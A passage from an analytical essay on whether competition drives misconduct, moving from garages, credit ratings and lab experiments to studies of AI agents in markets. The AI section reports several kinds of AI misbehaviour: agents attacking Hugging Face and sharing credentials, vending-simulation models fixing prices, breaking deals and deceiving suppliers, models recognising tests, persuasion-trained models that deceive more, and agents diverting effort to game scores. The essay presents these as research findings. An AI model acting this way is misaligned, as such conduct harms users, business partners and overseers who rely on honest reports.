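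Cars are a harder test, because most of the pollution from a car affects people other than its buyer. But some buyers care about pollution anyway. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, model two carmakers with equally clean technology. If they compete hard, neither makes much profit, but one can escape by inventing a cleaner car that buyers will pay more for. The probability that it succeeds depends on how much it invests, and the best choice is

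z = (Δ/κ)(1 − 1/γ^δ).

Here Δ is the strength of competition, from 0.5 when the firms collude to 1 when they compete fully. κ is the cost of research, γ is how many times cleaner the new car is, and δ is how much buyers care. If buyers don't care, δ and z are both zero, however strong the competition.

Suppose κ is 1 and γ is 2. If buyers care a fair amount (δ = 0.5), moving from collusion to full competition raises the chance of a cleaner car from about 15% to 29%. If they care only a little (δ = 0.1), the chance rises from about 3% to 7%. But competition also lowers prices, so people buy more cars. When δ is 0.5, total pollution rises by about 24% despite the extra research. Competition reduces pollution in the model only if clean research is cheap enough.

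Aghion and colleagues tested the research part of this model with patents from 7,060 firms in the car industry, comparing 1998–2002 with 2008–2012. They counted patents for electric and hydrogen cars as clean and those for combustion engines as dirty. They used surveys from 25 countries to measure how willing people were to pay to protect the environment, and assigned these attitudes to each firm according to where it had sought patents in earlier decades, a stand-in for where it sold its products.

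When environmental concern among a firm's buyers rose by one standard deviation, the firm increased its clean patents by 16% more than its dirty ones. Where competition was also one standard deviation above average, the difference was 20%. When buyers' concern was average, competition had almost no effect. This supports a slightly broader form of the condition, in which the person choosing must either bear the harm or care about it. The study measures patents rather than emissions, so it can't show whether competition made the air cleaner.

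For competition to favour clean cars, buyers must also be able to tell which cars are clean, and buyers of Volkswagen's diesels could not. When customers can't check a claim, competition rewards firms for looking responsible, which may be much cheaper than acting responsibly.

### How far the condition reaches

| Setting | Who chooses | Who bears most of the harm | What happened with more rivals |
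|---|---|---|---|
| Car inspections in New York | Drivers | People who breathe the exhaust | More cars passed |
| American credit ratings | Companies that sell bonds | Investors | Higher, less accurate ratings, though economists dispute this |
| Chinese industry | Buyers of the goods | Other taxpayers | Firms hid more profit |
| English hospitals | Patients and their doctors | Patients | Better management and survival |
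| Carmakers | Car buyers | Mostly other people | More clean inventions where buyers cared |

The condition fits all five main studies, but this is weaker support than it seems, because it is easy to find a rule that fits five known results. The best evidence comes from comparisons within individual studies. In New York, competition had no effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations, or at stations that served only their own fleets. The car study also measured buyers' attitudes separately and found that they changed the effect of competition. A stronger test would change who picks the supplier while keeping the number of rivals the same, for example by having the state assign each car to a station.

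Even where customers want misconduct, competition may not produce it. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) uses a model to show that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. New York's garages had little room to specialise, since they sold the same test at a fixed price. Competition might have done less harm if the garages could have won customers by charging less.

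The condition also fits the fur and slave trades. Competition helped the hunters near York Factory and the planters, who could choose whom to deal with. It did not help later hunters or the captives, who had no say in the trade.

None of these studies measured force or political influence, so they support the competition hypothesis only for harm to outsiders. In New York and China, the firms that broke the rules most readily were often the weakest, such as garages in their first year and factories at a disadvantage to their rivals. They cheated to survive, and there is little sign that cheating gave them power they could use for anything else.

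## Laboratory experiments on markets and moral behaviour

Firms choose where to compete, so field studies can never completely rule out other explanations for an apparent effect of competition. In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people to compete or not. The two groups will then be alike on average, so a large difference in their behaviour must come from what the researchers had them do. But if the researchers change several things at once, they can't tell which one mattered. Economists have made this objection to the most famous of these experiments.

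### Ten euros or a mouse

In May 2012 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn money to let a laboratory mouse die. Participants watched a video of mice dying in gas before making their choice. The mice were healthy but left over from animal research, and the laboratories would otherwise have killed them all. Participants learned this only afterwards. Falk and Szech published the results in 2013 as *Morals and Markets*, and *Homo Moralis* (Deckers, Falk and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure in more detail.

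Of the 124 people who decided alone whether to take €10 or save a mouse, 46% took the money. Others traded in pairs. The seller started with a mouse, and if the buyer and seller agreed on a price, they divided €20 between them and the mouse died. At a price of €12, for example, the seller got €12 and the buyer got €8. There were ten rounds, and the experimenters carried out the result of one chosen at random. Falk and Szech counted sellers as willing to let a mouse die for €10 if they sold for €10 or less in any round. By that measure, 72% of the 36 sellers in pairs were willing, as were 76% of the 54 sellers in larger markets with seven buyers and nine sellers each.

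Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Irlenbusch and Saxler quote three features of markets that Falk and Szech thought important: traders can share the guilt, they learn what other people consider acceptable, and the setting draws their attention to material things.

Even if this conclusion is right, it reveals little about the effect of competition. Most of the increase appeared in the pairs, where the buyer and seller had no rivals. Adding rivals raised the share of willing sellers by only four percentage points, which could easily be chance in such small groups.

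Prices in the larger market fell from round to round, and Falk and Szech took this as a further sign of moral decay. But when Sutter and his co-authors varied the number of buyers and sellers in a similar market, they found that prices depended mainly on those numbers and not on whether trading harmed anyone. With nine sellers and seven buyers, at least two sellers must go without a sale, so sellers have a reason to accept lower prices whatever they are selling. A seller who refused to trade also saved only her own mouse, and the buyer could go to another seller.

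### One decision or ten

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, objected that the market differed from the individual decision in too many ways. It added a second decision-maker, bargaining over the price, and ten rounds of which only one would count. They also argued that most shoppers can only accept or refuse a fixed price, so the person deciding alone about €10 was closer to an ordinary customer than the traders were.

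They preferred to compare the share of mice that died, which hardly differed between the two settings. It was 45.9% when people decided alone and 47.7% when they traded in pairs. A mouse died in the market only if both traders agreed, so some mice survived even though the seller was willing to trade.

Falk and Szech replied that if 45.9% of people would let a mouse die for €10, only about 21% of pairs (0.459 × 0.459) should consist of two such people, so over twice as many mice died in the market as expected. Breyer and Weimann answered that the 21% figure is too low, because a seller who wants only €5 can also trade with a buyer who wants €14. They are right, but they did not show that such pairs are common enough to explain the whole gap.

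In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir ran an experiment in Zurich to test whether the number of rounds could explain the original result. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for an operation for a leprosy patient in India. In the market, two people could agree to split 20 francs, which cancelled the donation. Outside the market, one person decided which splits to accept, while a partner received a share but had no say. In each setting, some people decided once and others decided in ten rounds. Participants probably knew that taking the money was questionable, since 61 of 62 people in a separate group expected most others to call it socially unacceptable.

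The table gives the share of people willing to take 10 euros or francs, or less, at least once.

| Experiment | Individual, one decision | Market, one round | Individual, ten rounds | Market, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and Szech (mouse) | 46% | Not tested | Not tested | 72% |
| Bartling and colleagues (leprosy) | 41% | 42% | 69% | 75% |

Bartling and colleagues reproduced the gap between the first and last columns almost exactly. But the market made very little difference when the number of rounds was the same, while increasing the number of rounds from one to ten made a large difference with or without a market.

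Part of the effect of repetition comes from how willingness is counted, since someone who refuses the money nine times and takes it once counts as willing. If everyone took the money at random one time in ten, 10% would count as willing after one round and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, after ten. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median choice instead of the least generous one, the share was 57% in both ten-round groups. This is still well above 41%, so repetition seems to have changed behaviour as well.

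About 60% of the people who decided alone for ten rounds changed their price at least once. Almost 90% of them counted as willing by their least generous choice, but only 42% by their most generous one. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat one good decision as a licence for a worse one later, though the experiment was not designed to test this. People may also have taken each decision less seriously because it had only a one in ten chance of counting.

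This result removes the best-known evidence that markets corrupt people, but it is only weak evidence that they don't. Each group had only about 100 decision-makers, so the researchers could have missed a real market effect of ten percentage points. They say they have not shown markets to be morally harmless in general.

### Paying more for a harmless product

Another experiment is closer to the tannery's situation. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, had some participants act as firms and others as consumers. A firm could make a product cheaply and harm a third person, or spend more to reduce the harm. Consumers could then choose which version to buy.

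In Switzerland, many firms and consumers kept avoiding the harm, and the more responsible product sold at a higher price. More competition among sellers generally did not change this. The result makes sense if some customers care about the harm. Suppose a third of leather buyers will pay an extra £8 for a hide from a tannery that treats its waste. One tannery can then survive by serving them, while its rivals compete for the other buyers and two-thirds of the waste still goes into the river.

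The same experiment also provides some evidence against markets, because participants showed less concern for the third person in the market than in comparable individual choices. This conflicts with the leprosy experiment, which Björn Bartling also worked on. The tasks differed in many ways, and nobody knows which difference explains the conflict.

Many people will pay to avoid harm, and this finding seems fairly reliable. FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful replication from 2019. In that study, whether the harm was concentrated or spread out made only a slight difference. If this holds outside the laboratory, customers who know about thinly spread pollution might care about it almost as much as about an injury to one person.

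Local norms may matter more than the number of sellers. Participants in China bought fewer of the responsible products than those in Switzerland. In a later experiment by Bartling's group, participants discussed the issue publicly, and the market share of these products in China then reached roughly the Swiss level, according to the German science news service idw. The group cautioned that it had not considered markets where people differ in income or nationality, which could make agreement harder.

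### Forty-five tests of one question

Each of these experiments turns a broad question into a specific task, and other researchers might have chosen a different one. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, measured how much the choice of design matters. They invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, with one group that competed and one that did not. They selected 50 of the 95 submitted designs at random, and 45 teams delivered working software. In January 2022, 18,123 people took part, about 400 for each design.

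The experiments varied in design. In one, participants solved puzzles and earned 10p for each correct answer they reported, and those in the competitive group earned another 70p if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen rival. The researchers measured how much people exaggerated. In another, the best of 25 people at a dull computer task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of 50p to give to charity. In a third, researchers awarded symbolic medals for performance, then let people pay a small amount to raise or lower the earnings of others in their group.

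Huber and colleagues expressed every result as a standardised effect, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. The pooled effect of competition was −0.086, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027, so competition made behaviour slightly worse. If half of people would behave badly without competition, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 53%. By comparison, the share of willing people in the mouse experiment rose from 46% to 72%.

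Even this small effect is a little uncertain. It shrank to −0.066 after an adjustment for four designs in which people dropped out of one group more than the other. Only the half of the designs that other teams had rated lower showed some evidence of harm from competition. But the teams had to register their plans in advance and Huber and colleagues reported every result, so nobody could leave out a disappointing one.

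The spread between designs was much larger than the average effect. Four designs gave strong evidence that competition worsened behaviour and one gave strong evidence that it improved behaviour. Some variation is inevitable in samples of 400, but Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects also differed, with a standard deviation of 0.169. The average sampling error was 0.108. The total uncertainty for one design picked at random is therefore

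√(0.169² + 0.108²) ≈ 0.20.

About 95% of the time, a single study would find an effect between −0.48 and 0.31, which runs from moderate harm to a smaller but clear benefit. Recruiting more people narrows that range only to between −0.42 and 0.25, because a larger sample doesn't remove the variation between designs. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about three in ten designs would find that competition improves behaviour, however many people took part. The same limit applies to the mouse and leprosy experiments, so neither can settle the general question alone.

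Shleifer expects competition to spread misconduct that gives an advantage over rivals, which suggests that competition should do more harm in designs where bad behaviour helps a participant win. This was true of 26 of the 45 designs, including the puzzle task, where exaggeration improved the chance of winning. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference in competition's effect between these designs and the other 19, though they had too few designs to detect a modest one. Whether bad behaviour helped a participant win, the kind of moral behaviour studied and the presence of a prize together explained only about 6% of the variation in true effects.

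### From participants to companies

These experiments test whether competition changes what a person is willing to do. They leave out bankruptcy, the process that matters most in the selection claim. A participant who refuses to cheat loses a pound or so and stays in the experiment, so a small effect on people's values does not rule out a large effect on which firms survive. The garages and factories in the field studies could go out of business, which may be one reason those studies found more consistent signs of misconduct.

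Companies also don't choose their managers at random. Deckers and colleagues tested people for Machiavellianism, a tendency to set aside moral norms without much emotion, and found that those who scored one standard deviation higher were about 8.5 percentage points more likely to let the mouse die. If ambitious companies tend to promote such people, an experiment with ordinary volunteers will understate how willing their managers are to do harm. It could overstate this willingness if companies prefer people with a reputation for honesty.

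A manager's position differs from a participant's in other ways. He may have a career to protect and far more than €10 at stake, but colleagues could report him and the public could learn his name. Online participants are anonymous strangers who never meet again. A manager can also split a decision between departments or leave it to a subordinate. Deckers and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which delegation, obedience to authority and shared responsibility affected moral behaviour. Those experiments may be more relevant to DuPont's 1984 meeting than the ones on competition, since pressure from rivals doesn't explain the decision made there.

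The experiments also have no real equivalent of a monopolist. Their control groups consist of people who are not competing, whereas a monopolist has customers, profits and a protected position to defend. Participants could not use their winnings to shut out a rival or change the rules, so the experiments measured harm, dishonesty and generosity but not the pursuit of power. To study power, researchers could let the winners of early rounds pay to rewrite the rules for later ones, and compare markets with one seller to markets with several.

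## Models and experiments with AI agents in markets

AI agents in a simulated market can go bankrupt or multiply, unlike people in a laboratory experiment. Researchers have used this to study whether competition affects the behaviour of AI systems in the way it is said to have affected that of corporations. Economists have mostly built mathematical models, while computer scientists have trained language models or put them in charge of imaginary businesses.

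### Selection among AI systems

Market selection normally acts on firms. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which it also acts on the software inside them. Firms produce output with machines and electricity. Each machine's software divides the machine's output between consumer goods and new machines, which run copies of the same software. People own the firms and decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can unplug a machine at any time.

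Suppose a machine produces enough in its lifetime to build 1.5 new machines. Efficient software builds one replacement and turns the rest of the output into consumer goods. A copying error then creates software that builds 1.01 machines. If every machine gets the same electricity, the number of machines running the faulty software grows by 1% a generation, while the number running the efficient software stays the same. After 1,000 generations, the faulty group is about 21,000 times its original size. Nobody designed it to take over, and unlike in Hendrycks's argument about natural selection, the machines never compete with people directly.

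If buyers can read the software perfectly, the price of the faulty machines can fall to zero. Firms then have little reason to give them electricity, and the efficient economy survives. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the efficient economy is stable only when machines produce nothing but more machines, which leaves people with nothing to consume.

Ely and Szentes also considered the case in between, where buyers see an imperfect signal of how many machines a firm has produced. They proved that even if this signal is almost perfect, the only stable outcome is still no consumption. Small errors are hard to detect, and as an error gets smaller, its penalty shrinks faster than its advantage. Suppose building a fraction d of an extra machine raises the software's growth by d but lowers it by 20d², because buyers sometimes notice and pay less. An error of 0.1 then gains 10% and loses 20%,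 so it dies out, but an error of 0.01 gains 1% and loses only 0.2%, so it spreads.

The result describes a state the economy can settle into. It doesn't cover how long the change would take or what people would do when goods became scarce. It also doesn't support either side in the argument about competition and monopoly, because the model has only perfectly competitive firms and no monopolist to compare them with. The damage comes from rivalry between pieces of software, which might continue inside a single firm that owned every machine.

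Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, goes further by removing human control altogether, and asks whether AI agents could keep each other in line. His agents run farms, half of which grow barley and half hops. Each round has three steps:

1. Each farm plants a seed and harvests its crop.
2. Chance pairs each barley farm with a hops farm, and the two make beer only if both agree to trade.
3. Each farm sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion.

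Some farms become vacant in every round. Farms that invested more are more likely to take over the vacant ones, which then follow the new owner's rules.

Suppose 99 out of 100 farms give half their beer to humans and one keeps everything. The selfish farm invests twice as much as any other, so it wins about 2% of vacant farms despite being 1% of all farms. The selfish share roughly doubles with each generation at first, and simple altruism eventually disappears. A scrupulous firm here only grows more slowly, whereas in Shleifer's account it suffers because its rivals cut their prices.

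The generous farms could refuse to trade with selfish ones, which would leave a selfish barley farm without hops. But while everyone shares, farms that don't check their partners do just as well as farms that do. Farms that don't check can therefore become common by chance, and selfish farms can then trade with them. Requiring partners to check their own partners only moves the problem up a level. Chassang proves that no finite number of levels is enough, but that a rule that refers to itself can work. Each farm trades only with farms that share and that follow this same rule, so a farm that drops any part of it loses all its partners.

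Even this rule works only while selfish farms make up less than one third of the population. At 40%, for example, a selfish farm finds a willing partner 40% of the time and invests all its beer, an average of 0.4 units. An enforcing farm finds a partner 60% of the time but invests only half its beer, an average of 0.3 units, so enforcing farms become less common. If rare mutations turn each kind of farm into the other at equal rates, a population of ten farms will spend only about 0.2% of its time dominated by enforcing farms, and larger populations even less.

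Chassang's solution is to use pragmatic enforcers, which share and exclude others only when they form a large majority, and otherwise act like selfish farms. With suitable thresholds, all farms are pragmatic enforcers at least half the time, and humans then get their beer. But humans may get nothing while the enforcers are in the minority.

He then had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, make the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each farm had a short list of written rules, which its trading partner could read and which the model revised after every round. The table gives averages over ten runs for each set of starting rules.

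| Starting rules | Share of beer sent to humans | Units sent to humans | Total beer | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give half the beer to humans | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who don't enforce such rules | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Share and refuse less when others share less | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

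Strict enforcement raised the humans' share but prevented so many trades that the humans got hardly any more beer than under the simpler rule. The pragmatic farms sent the most, though the evidence for their lead is borderline. Sharing declined under all four sets of rules, falling to about 6% by the last 20 rounds under the first three. The rules on sharing usually became weaker or conditional, or gave way to notes about which seeds grew best; they rarely vanished at once.

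Competition may not explain all of this decline. Generous farms expanded less, but the model also rewrote every farm's rules each round based on recent results, and that alone could have eroded the commitments. Assigning vacant farms at random would show how much of the decline came from selection.

The method also needs many independent producers who can read each other's rules, and Chassang accepts that it can't work if production becomes heavily concentrated. A single owner of all the farms would face no pressure from rivals, but nobody could refuse to trade with it.

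Chassang sees a partial parallel in the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 while working on evaluation tasks. The agents swapped techniques and credentials on a message board. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that its task was impossible and that there were "peers doing it". Another called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused. The agents spread ideas rather than copies of themselves. Because they were cooperating, the incident is evidence that a bad practice can spread among AI agents even without competition.

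### Markets that restrain AI agents

Prices may also discourage misconduct. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that each give an AI agent some computing capacity, A. The agent uses part of it, a, for the firm's work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the job properly. It chooses b to maximise

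J = m(X)·Π(A − b) + f(b).

Π is the firm's profit and f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. X is the total capacity that agents divert across the economy. Diversion makes a disaster that hits every firm more likely, and m(X) is the fraction of profits that people can expect to keep once they allow for that risk. The agent diverts capacity until

m(X)·Π′ = ψ/(b₀ + b).

The left side is the expected profit the firm loses when the agent diverts one more unit. The right side is the extra score the agent gains. It is larger when the agent puts more weight, ψ, on the score, and it shrinks as the agent diverts more, at a rate set by the constant b₀.

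Prices affect how profitable useful AI is. Suppose the firms make software with AI and human engineers. If all the agents divert more capacity from real work, the engineers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer engineers and wages fall. The lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which draws some capacity back to real work. This mechanism differs from market selection because it doesn't require any firm to go bankrupt.

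When the shared risk of disaster looks high, honest work seems less worthwhile to an agent, because a disaster would destroy profits but not the agent's test score. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, the economy can settle with agents diverting either 3% or 87% of their capacity. At 3%, the chance of disaster is about 14% and people can expect to keep 86% of profits. At 87%, the chance is about 99% and they can expect to keep 2%, so an agent that cares about profit has almost no reason to protect it.

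Pinter also asked four AI models for plausible values. Each model's central answers gave only one possible outcome, and across the four, agents diverted between 1% and 7% of capacity. These figures are guesses, since nobody has measured how much capacity agents divert.

He then put many firms under one controller, which is the closest his model comes to monopoly. A large controller takes into account that diverting capacity lowers the wages its firms pay, which makes diversion more attractive. But it also bears more of the risk it creates. If N equal controllers run all the firms, the condition becomes

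ψ/(b₀ + b) = m·Π′·[1 − ℓ/N + (1 − ℓ)·e·a/(γN)].

Here ℓ measures how much output depends on labour, γ measures how much it depends on useful AI, and e measures how quickly m falls as diversion rises. The second term in the brackets is the wage effect and the third is the risk effect. In the example with the devastating disaster, the risk effect is larger, so a single controller would divert less than many small agents. With the milder risks that the AI models suggested, the wage effect is at least four times as large as the risk effect, so a single controller would divert more. The formula therefore does not support either hypothesis in general.

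Competition can also help a user who gets advice from several biased AI systems. Imagine a doctor who consults two models, each made by a different drug company. Each model scores a treatment by its benefit to the patient, plus 2 points if the treatment is its maker's drug. Neither model is well aligned with the doctor, but the average of their scores is the patient's benefit plus 1 point for either drug, so it ranks the two drugs exactly as the doctor would.

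Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, generalise this example. Let u be the user's objective and U₁ to U_k the objectives of k AI providers. The condition is that some weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative, and some constant c satisfy

|w₁U₁ + … + w_kU_k + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action the user might take and every state of the world, where ε is small. In words, some weighted mixture of the providers' objectives must come close to the user's. The providers first fix how their models will converse, and the user then decides how to use them. If a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to the best decision, competing models that meet the condition will do so too. And if the user tries out all the models and then relies on the best one, the result is still nearly as good as having an aligned model.

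Collina and colleagues tested whether such mixtures exist. They wrote a prompt to represent a person's moral views, had a language model rephrase it 100 times, and compared the resulting judgments on 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best mixture matched the original much better than any single version did. They got similar results with film ratings and opinion polls.

Mixing can cancel opposed biases, but not a bias that every provider shares. If the patient would do best without any drug, both companies still have a reason to want their models to recommend one. AI providers might similarly all profit from users who spend more time with their products.

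The theorem also covers only the user's interests. The field studies of garages and hospitals suggested that competition leads suppliers to serve whoever chooses them, and competing AI advisers could likewise serve their user very well at other people's expense.

### Rewards for approval and instructions to make a profit

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. A model wrote two sales pitches for a real product, and 20 simulated customers, played by another language model, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitch. They did the same with campaign statements for election candidates and with social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

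The table shows results for the more successful of the two training methods, in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests with the untrained one. A third language model judged which messages were deceptive.

| Task | Model | Gain in points | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
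| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not state the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The gain in persuasiveness extended beyond simulated customers to real people, who chose the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons.

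The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look neater than it was, because they pair Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. The largest figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is the increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and education instead of by short biographies, misleading sales pitches still became more common, but disinformation in elections did not change on average.

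El and Zou blame competition, but their experiment didn't vary how much competition there was. The audience always chose between two messages, and during training both came from the same model. A monopolist that trained a model to get customers to say yes would reward exaggeration too. The experiment therefore tests the effect of training a model to win the approval of people who can't check the facts. More rivals could make the exaggeration worse, or reduce it if they exposed each other's lies.

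*The Profit Alignment Problem* studied the effect of the goal itself, without competitors. Eight language models played a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer of cleaning products. Each read one of three worrying documents. The first showed accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters. The second reported far more near misses on one shift than on the others, and the third reported an eye-irritation score on the borderline between two hazard classes. In every document, an expert at the company offered a reassuring explanation.

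In two-thirds of the 3,600 trials, the instructions added that the main objective was to maximise profit. They also warned against missing serious risks. The simpler version of the profit instruction increased the rate at which the models dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points, and cut the share of trials in which they recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of trials with or without the instruction, but with it they used financial arguments to dismiss the risk more often.

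The instruction made OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini over 15 points more dismissive but hardly changed Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the eight models is among today's strongest. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer.

Some goals other than profit were also harmful. In a further test on four of the models, telling them to maximise growth or efficiency made them more dismissive by 9.7 points, compared with 8.3 for profit and a negligible 0.6 for safety.

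Pressure from rivals can't explain these results, just as it can't explain DuPont's 1984 decision about PFOA. Competition could still contribute by making companies more likely to give their AI systems such instructions.

### Price-fixing between vending machines

The AI testing company Andon Labs puts language models in charge of simulated vending machines. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson 2025) introduced the test to measure whether a model can run a simple business coherently over a long period. It also tests how well a model can acquire capital, which an AI would need in many imagined disasters. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. In the "arena" version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

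Price-fixing appeared in several arena tests. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with its competitors in early 2026. In July, Andon Labs set Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

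Suppose three machines agree to charge $2.15 a bottle and share 300 customers a day, who always buy from the cheapest. Each sells 100 bottles and makes a profit of $65. If one machine undercuts the others by a cent, it sells all 300 bottles and makes $192. Once the others match its price, each makes $64. Breaking the agreement therefore earns the machine an extra $127 a day until the others react, and loses it only $1 a day afterwards.

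Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian account, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, that Opus 5's water sales then fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement. The management never intervened, because Andon Labs had set it up to send only a stock reply.

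*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 went on to break 11 agreements and that lying won it a record $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also gives that figure as Opus 5's average balance. But Andon Labs' leaderboard lists the same amount for runs without competitors, so the figure can't be evidence that cheating rivals is profitable. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a brief summary of the company's findings, reports that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the arena without deceiving anyone.

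Claude Fable 5 made the clearest attempt to gain power over a rival. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model's plan to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and dictate his prices, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Fable 5 was also the only model to propose price-fixing in an arena contest with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

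Newer models have not always behaved this way. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four arena games without colluding. But Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

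The same three models also ran machines alone, so this test allows a comparison between one seller and several.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance with two rivals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Each model ended up with less money when it faced competition, as ordinary firms do. To find out whether competition also made the models less honest, researchers could count the lies each one told suppliers with and without rivals, since it has suppliers in both cases.

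Cartels may form easily wherever AI agents can talk to each other. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, reports that every language model tested in a simulated auction used the messaging channel to agree on prices, although the instructions had not suggested it. A cartel gives competing firms some of the control over prices that a monopolist already has. Competition gives firms a reason to form a cartel, but it also gives them a reason to cheat on the agreement.

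These simulations are a rough guide to how AI would run real businesses. A model may behave differently when it suspects a test. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending simulation, recalled details from the paper about it, and suspected that suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. The models also earn far less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra, one of the best models, made.

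Andon Labs has since tested AI agents on running real businesses, in its *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three leading models started five businesses each, with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89; it spent little and sold nothing. Over so short a period, selection would favour the firm that did least.

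### Power, deception and neglect

| Work | What the AI systems did | Did it vary competition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ely and Szentes | Took over resources | No |
| Chassang | Took over farms and gave humans less | No, it varied the farms' rules |
| Pinter | Diverted capacity from their owners | Yes, through the number of controllers |
| Collina and colleagues | Gave biased advice | Partly, through the mix of providers |
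| El and Zou | Deceived an audience | No |
| *The Profit Alignment Problem* | Neglected safety warnings | No |
| Vending simulations | Fixed prices, sought control over a rival and deceived suppliers | Yes, but the published comparison covers only earnings |

Power appears only where an agent can keep what it gains and use it later, as when machines build more machines, farms buy more farms, or vending businesses reinvest their profits. El and Zou's models wrote a single message, and the financial assistants reviewed a single document, so neither had anything to accumulate. Those experiments are evidence of deception and neglect, but they couldn't have detected power-seeking even if the models were prone to it. Pinter's agents take control of resources, but they use them to raise a test score and gain no lasting influence.

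The power in the two evolutionary models also differs from the power that a lobbying company or an armed trader seeks. Selfish farms spread because they invest more, without planning to weaken anyone. Fable 5's scheme to make a rival dependent on it is closer to how those companies behaved, but it is one plan from one model in a simulation.

None of these studies lets an agent use force, and hardly any includes a government that it could influence. The closest an agent comes to lobbying is when Sol asks the management to punish a competitor for matching Sol's price, which resembles the private favours in Cowgill and colleagues' earlier model. A simulation in which the management sometimes granted such requests, and charged for them, could test whether AI agents spend more on influence when they have more rivals.

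## Where the comparison between corporations and AI breaks down

The history of companies is a guide to AI only where AI systems share the features that led companies to seek power or refrain from seeking it. The most obvious difference is that AI systems have no employees.

### Employees who can refuse

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in detail against the comparison in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. He writes that even a tobacco company consists entirely of people, who might balk if it tried to turn them into paperclips. Executives may also pass up a profitable crime because they fear being punished themselves. The people who arranged the murder of a rival company's chief executive, for example, would take the greatest risk but share the benefit with others. Employees who object can leak documents to journalists or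 regulators.

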